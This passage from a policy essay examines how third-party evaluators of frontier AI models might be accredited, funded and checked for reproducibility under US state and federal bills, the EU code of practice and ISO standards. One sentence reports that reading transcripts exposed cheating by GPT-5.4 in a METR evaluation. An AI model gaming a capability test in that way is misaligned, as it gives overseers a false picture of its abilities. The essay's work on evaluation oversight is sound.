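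The audit covers the developer's compliance, so it need not include any test of a model. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) explains that the auditor judges whether the developer has substantially complied with the act and assesses the developer's internal controls. Auditors need appropriate expertise and must follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices". In accountancy, that phrase refers to an established body of rules. Evaluators of dangerous capabilities have no equivalent yet, so two competent auditors could reasonably disagree about how to meet this requirement.

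A laboratory like Fenwick would be involved earlier. The act requires each large developer to publish a safety framework that covers, among other things, its use of third-party evaluators, and to disclose their involvement in its risk assessments. An auditor could confirm that the developer had hired Fenwick and published a summary of Fenwick's findings without checking whether a second laboratory would also have found 42%.

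The engrossed bill on the Illinois General Assembly's website requires the audit report to describe "the methodology of the audit and the nature of the information reviewed". The lead auditor must sign the report, and the developer must keep an unredacted copy for as long as a frontier model is deployed, plus five years. This retention rule does not cover the transcripts and settings needed to repeat a test. The developer publishes the report with redactions for trade secrets, cybersecurity and public safety. If the auditor's working papers reach the state, they are exempt from freedom of information requests. This secrecy is sensible where the papers contain working attacks, but it means that only state officials could ask for a second review.

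### Connecticut and the federal bills

Connecticut's HB 5222, passed in May 2026, creates a pilot that lets the Department of Consumer Protection approve up to five independent verification organizations (IVOs) to assess AI systems against the state's risk standards. According to Kalkar and colleagues, a company that passes can use the result as "evidentiary support" in civil cases. The company would therefore benefit directly from a favourable verdict, and anyone suing it would have just as much reason to want the test repeated.

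The FRONTIER AI Act, introduced in Congress in July 2026, would have IVOs licensed by the Department of Commerce assess very large developers every six months. CAISI, which is part of the department's NIST, would develop evaluation frameworks and standards. NIST already accredits security laboratories through NVLAP, so Congress could make accreditation a condition of the licence without creating a new institution.

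A separate federal discussion draft from June 2026, the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, would have CAISI issue the licences itself and would protect IVOs from lawsuits except for wilful misconduct. A laboratory that carelessly reported a low score would then face little risk from lawsuits, so the quality of its work would depend almost entirely on CAISI's supervision.

| Measure | Status the evaluator needs | What it requires on competence or methods | Timing |
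|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 813 | Voluntary designation | Expertise in assessing risk, and a list of proposed methods | Criteria due by January 2028 |
| California AB 1405 | Registration, compulsory for covered audits | Specified information and a signed statement | From January 2029 |
| Illinois SB 315 | No designating authority specified | Expertise, independence and accepted auditing standards | Audits from January 2028 |
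| Connecticut HB 5222 | State approval, for at most five IVOs | Assessment against risk standards set by the state | Passed in May 2026 |
| FRONTIER AI Act | Licence through the Department of Commerce | Frameworks and standards that CAISI would develop | Bill only |

### Reproducibility in the EU code

European Union rules apply more to evaluations of AI models than to the organisations that perform them. The AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk to evaluate them. Providers can sign the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice to show how they meet their duties, and Appendix 3 of the code calls for evaluations with internal validity, external validity and reproducibility. None of the US measures mentions reproducibility as directly. But the code applies to the developers that sign it, so it gives outside laboratories no recognised status.

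*GPAI Evaluations Standards Taskforce* (Paskov, Berglund and colleagues, 2024), a RAND working paper written partly for the people drafting the code, uses the same three qualities. A result is internally valid if it is true of the test setting and does not come from a flaw in the method. It is externally valid if it is a good guide to the model's behavior elsewhere. The paper gives the example of Meta's safety test of Llama 3, which measured how readily the model complied with harmful requests. Anyone with the weights can cheaply remove the safeguards by further training, so the result was a poor guide to the real risk, even if Meta ran the test well.

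Their definition of reproducibility is narrower than a metrologist's. It means getting consistent results with the same data, code, methods and conditions, which corresponds to re-running the original code. A developer could meet this definition without involving a second organisation. Paskov and colleagues include a fourth quality, portability, which is how easily different institutions can run the same evaluation on their own equipment. Portability would help a second laboratory most, but it is not one of the three qualities in the code.

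They also list what an evaluator should release securely or document, including random seeds, output data, code, hardware and elicitation methods. They accept that some evaluations cannot be reproduced, but want the evaluator to justify this carefully.

### Existing accreditation of AI laboratories

Kalkar and colleagues conclude that neither the criteria nor the institutions to accredit or certify AI evaluators currently exist. This is a judgement about the whole field and does not rest on a search of each country's register of accredited laboratories, so a national accreditation body may already have granted a narrow scope that includes some tests of language models. Such an accreditation could support a claim about dangerous capabilities only if its scope named the kind of test.

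Accreditation to certify AI management systems could easily be confused with accreditation to evaluate AI models. ISO/IEC 42006 sets requirements for organisations that certify AI management systems, so an accreditation body can assess these certifiers. A certifier accredited in this way has shown that it can judge how a company organises its work on AI, but not that it can elicit a model's capabilities.

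### Proposals for setting and checking standards

Paskov and colleagues propose an EU task force of vetted independent researchers to write evaluation standards and keep them up to date. It could sit within the AI Act's scientific panel of independent experts or its advisory forum. The forum's permanent members include CEN, the European standards committee, which cooperates formally with ISO, so the task force's work could feed into international standards. The task force would give accreditation bodies something more specific than ISO/IEC 17025 to assess laboratories against, but would not accredit laboratories itself. It could also revise its standards much faster than ISO, whose current edition of ISO/IEC 17025 dates from 2017.

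Britain has treated the subject as industrial policy. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025) counts more than 524 companies in the country's AI assurance market and values it at about £1.01 billion in 2024. Third-party firms make up a relatively small part of the market and face many barriers. The market also covers much more than frontier testing, which a few dozen organisations do worldwide, according to one industry estimate. A scheme designed for the whole market might therefore suit a laboratory like Fenwick badly. The government's website now labels the roadmap as a publication of the 2024 to 2026 Starmer government, so the plans in it may not bind the present government.

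*We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026), from the Federation of American Scientists, makes the most direct call for accreditation. It proposes a federal clearinghouse that would accredit auditing firms against minimum standards, collect fees from developers and assign auditors to audits. Nicholas Garcia and Caroline Siegel Singh, who wrote it, compare this with the car and aircraft industries, where manufacturers are not the only judges of their own products' safety. They think recent Supreme Court decisions have weakened the independence of federal agencies, so they would have the government oversee private auditors instead of testing models itself. The fee would be optional, so a developer that expected a bad result could decline to join.

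Kalkar and colleagues propose introducing requirements in stages. An oversight body would start by requiring technical expertise, knowledge of the subject and documented quality management, which it can check now. As researchers validate evaluation methods, using those methods would become a condition of designation too. The body would inspect a mix of randomly selected jobs, high-stakes jobs and jobs that drew credible complaints. If it found an unsupported conclusion, the evaluator would have to redo the analysis or testing at its own expense.

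They also want evaluators to take proficiency tests run in line with ISO/IEC 17043, the standard for organisers of such tests. Where feasible, the organiser would disguise the tests as routine work, as the Houston forensic laboratory does. But these tests seem designed mainly for individuals, who would earn a professional certificate. The result of an AI evaluation also depends on the harness, the computing budget and how the team divides its work. A laboratory with certified staff could still do a poor job of eliciting a model's capabilities, so organisers should test whole laboratories as well.

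Keeping certificates current would also be a problem. Kalkar and colleagues mention a privacy qualification that holders renew every two years, and they put the average gap between a leading developer's model releases at about two months. A two-year certificate would span about 12 releases.

### Paying for the second result

Funding matters to reproducibility when a result is unwelcome. SB 813 lets an IVO accept payment at market rates from the company it assesses, but forbids any payment that depends on the result. This ban addresses bribery, but Fenwick could comply fully and still know that it might lose the next contract if it reported a score above the developer's threshold.

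Kalkar and colleagues compare this with the credit rating agencies before the financial crisis of 2008. Banks paid government-designated agencies to rate their securities, and a bank that did not get a top rating from one agency could go to another. AI developers could also try several laboratories to get a better result. If results from laboratories like the four in the example centred on 55%, about a quarter would fall below 50%, the score at which the developer has to delay its release. If the laboratories' errors were independent, a developer that tried two would have about a 45% chance of at least one result below 50%, and a developer that tried three would have a chance of nearly 60%. If the developer published only the lowest score, the public would be misled even if every laboratory were honest and competent.

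The clearinghouse would prevent this by assigning the auditor. Kalkar and colleagues go further and propose a fund that developers must pay into without any say in how it is spent. Part of it would be reserved for replication and retesting, and neither the funders nor the original evaluator could veto the reserve's use. The fund's administrator would pay evaluators for completing agreed stages of work, with no extra pay for finding more failures.

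The proposals leave open what should trigger a replication. One good trigger would be a result so close to a threshold that normal variation between laboratories could move it to the other side. The administrator should also replicate some evaluations chosen at random. If it replicated only those with alarming results, it would correct errors that make a model look dangerous but miss errors that make one look safe.

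Someone also has to report the second result. An IVO's annual report under SB 813 covers its standards and methodologies, relevant changes to its governance and funding, and changes to its application. It need not include any evaluation findings. Under the confidentiality clause of ISO/IEC 17025, an accredited laboratory could likewise report its findings only to its client. Kalkar and colleagues propose sending the full findings to the oversight body and requiring a short public statement on every evaluation. "Insufficient evidence" would be a valid result if the developer withheld information, so the developer could not pass by refusing to provide it.

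### Objections to early accreditation

Industry groups opposed the California laws because of their timing. BSA, which represents software companies, called a state framework for IVOs "premature". Laura Bennett of the California Chamber of Commerce used the same word about AB 1405, according to Citizen Portal's account of a committee hearing. She argued that without objective standards for judging auditors, a registry would promote "inconsistent or questionable audit quality" and create distrust.

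Her argument has some force against AB 1405, since a registration number is no evidence of skill. But it supports writing standards, and BSA welcomed amendments that removed the state's duty to develop them. BSA objected partly because the framework was specific to one state, so it might accept national or international standards. Until some body is assigned to write them, however, nobody can tell how long the "premature" objection will apply.

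Researchers worry instead that accreditation would freeze immature methods. Paskov and colleagues caution that rigid standards could hold back a young field and even do harm. An accredited test could become outdated quickly. On the hardest tier of FrontierMath, the best models went from solving almost nothing to almost everything within 14 months. A laboratory accredited for that test at its launch would have had a nearly useless scope of accreditation soon after its first annual renewal.

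Supporters can reply that ISO/IEC 17025 leaves the choice of method to the laboratory, and that a flexible scope allows changes between visits. Ohio's HB 628, which proposes a licence for IVOs, would let the state revoke a licence if the holder's methods become obsolete. These answers help the laboratory more than the people who rely on its score. If a contract or regulation sets a limit of 50% on version 3 of Fenwick's servers, a developer whose model passes that version has little reason to want version 4. Regulators could avoid this by specifying a capability and a scope instead of a particular task set, and by requiring the laboratory to justify its current version.

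Kalkar and colleagues favour designation but fear that a lucrative market could reduce evaluation to streamlined checklists without scientific rigour. A laboratory with four days and a fixed fee might complete every item without investigating a transcript that looked odd. Yet some of the most useful discoveries in AI evaluation came from steps that are easy to put on a checklist, such as reading successful transcripts, which exposed the cheating in METR's test of GPT-5.4.

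Checklists are better at catching known mistakes than new ones. Kalkar and colleagues therefore want evaluators to record a plan before testing begins and to report planned tests separately from later exploration. This lets the laboratory explore without presenting a chance finding as a planned result. They would also have the oversight body review changes to scope, budget or decision criteria that follow from new requests for information. A week-long review would take longer than some evaluators have with the model, so the plan should set aside time and money for exploration from the start.

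Small evaluators have reason to worry about the cost of accreditation, which brings fees, paperwork and validation work. Fenwick would need to build well over 100 servers to follow the advice on separating tuning from testing. AB 1405 may add to large firms' advantage, because it exempts licensed accountants who meet certain conditions from some of its reporting and independence requirements. If only a few big consultancies could afford to qualify, comparisons between laboratories would have fewer participants and be less informative.

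Kalkar and colleagues answer that requirements should depend on size, so a small IVO might need detailed protocols and conflict-of-interest declarations but no compliance department. Their fund would also pay for shared methods and training, and small specialists could join a consortium. Adjusting requirements for size is reasonable for paperwork but not for evidence, because a result of 42% needs as much support from a laboratory of nine people as from one of nine hundred. Shared reference models and task sets would probably help small laboratories more than lighter rules.

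The present arrangement also keeps new laboratories out. Developers choose their evaluators, and Kalkar and colleagues cite a finding that the two groups have overlapping social networks and similar ideas about risk. An unknown laboratory with excellent methods has no recognised way to prove itself, but a published proficiency result would give it one.

The last objection is that a seal of accreditation would mislead. A developer could announce that "an accredited laboratory" had tested its model, and few readers would check what the laboratory was accredited to test. Before 2008, investors relied on credit ratings rather than the analysis behind them. California's legislature seems to have seen some of this danger. The successive digests in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) show that an early draft would have had private bodies certify models. In a lawsuit over harm from a certified model, the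 court would have presumed that the developer had taken reasonable care unless the other side proved otherwise. The final act makes an audit "relevant to, but not conclusive of" such a case, and the agency must publish a statement that its criteria are not an endorsement of any AI system.

Many people who read a press release will not see a disclaimer on a government website. It would be more effective to let the laboratory use the accreditation mark only if the scope and main limitation are printed next to it: "accredited to measure how often a model breaks into servers from Fenwick's task set within 100 commands; not an assessment of safety". Some developers might then leave out the mark, which would also keep readers from mistaking it for an assessment of safety.

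### What a regulator could require now

The case for starting early is that some requirements don't depend on mature test methods. A laboratory can already keep complete transcripts, settings and grading decisions. It can also state its scoring rule, run a frozen open-weight model alongside the new one, and report what it could not check. The government institutes in the 2024 pilot explained a disagreement by comparing logs, even though they had no agreed standard for such tests.

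Sceptics can reply that records are of little use if nobody may read them, and the Illinois rules on redaction and working papers show how easily this could happen. An accreditation body would help, because its assessors can read confidential files without publishing them. But assessors only sample a laboratory's work when they visit, and might open the records of one job in 20. A regulator would need its own right to have a second laboratory examine the records of any evaluation that decides whether a model is released.

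A requirement to state uncertainty could also backfire. Most laboratories can currently estimate only how much their own score varies between runs. In the example with four laboratories, a range based on that variation alone was far too narrow. Official approval could make such a range look more trustworthy than it is. The remedy is to require laboratories to say what their range covers and, where true, that nobody has measured the variation between laboratories.

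Measuring it requires comparisons between laboratories, and opponents can fairly object that there are too few laboratories to grade one another. That is a good reason not to withdraw any laboratory's accreditation over the first few rounds. But organisers can get reliable statistics only by running comparisons, and even the early rounds would produce data needed for graded tests and honest uncertainty statements.

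Waiting would not postpone the audits either, because Illinois's requirement begins on 1 January 2028. California's criteria for IVOs are due the same day, and its registry does not have to open until a year later. Large developers will therefore be choosing their first auditors in 2027, while the California agency is still deciding what makes an auditor competent. If the agency wants records, uncertainty statements and comparisons to count in judging auditors, it has to put them into the drafts it discusses with its working groups that year.
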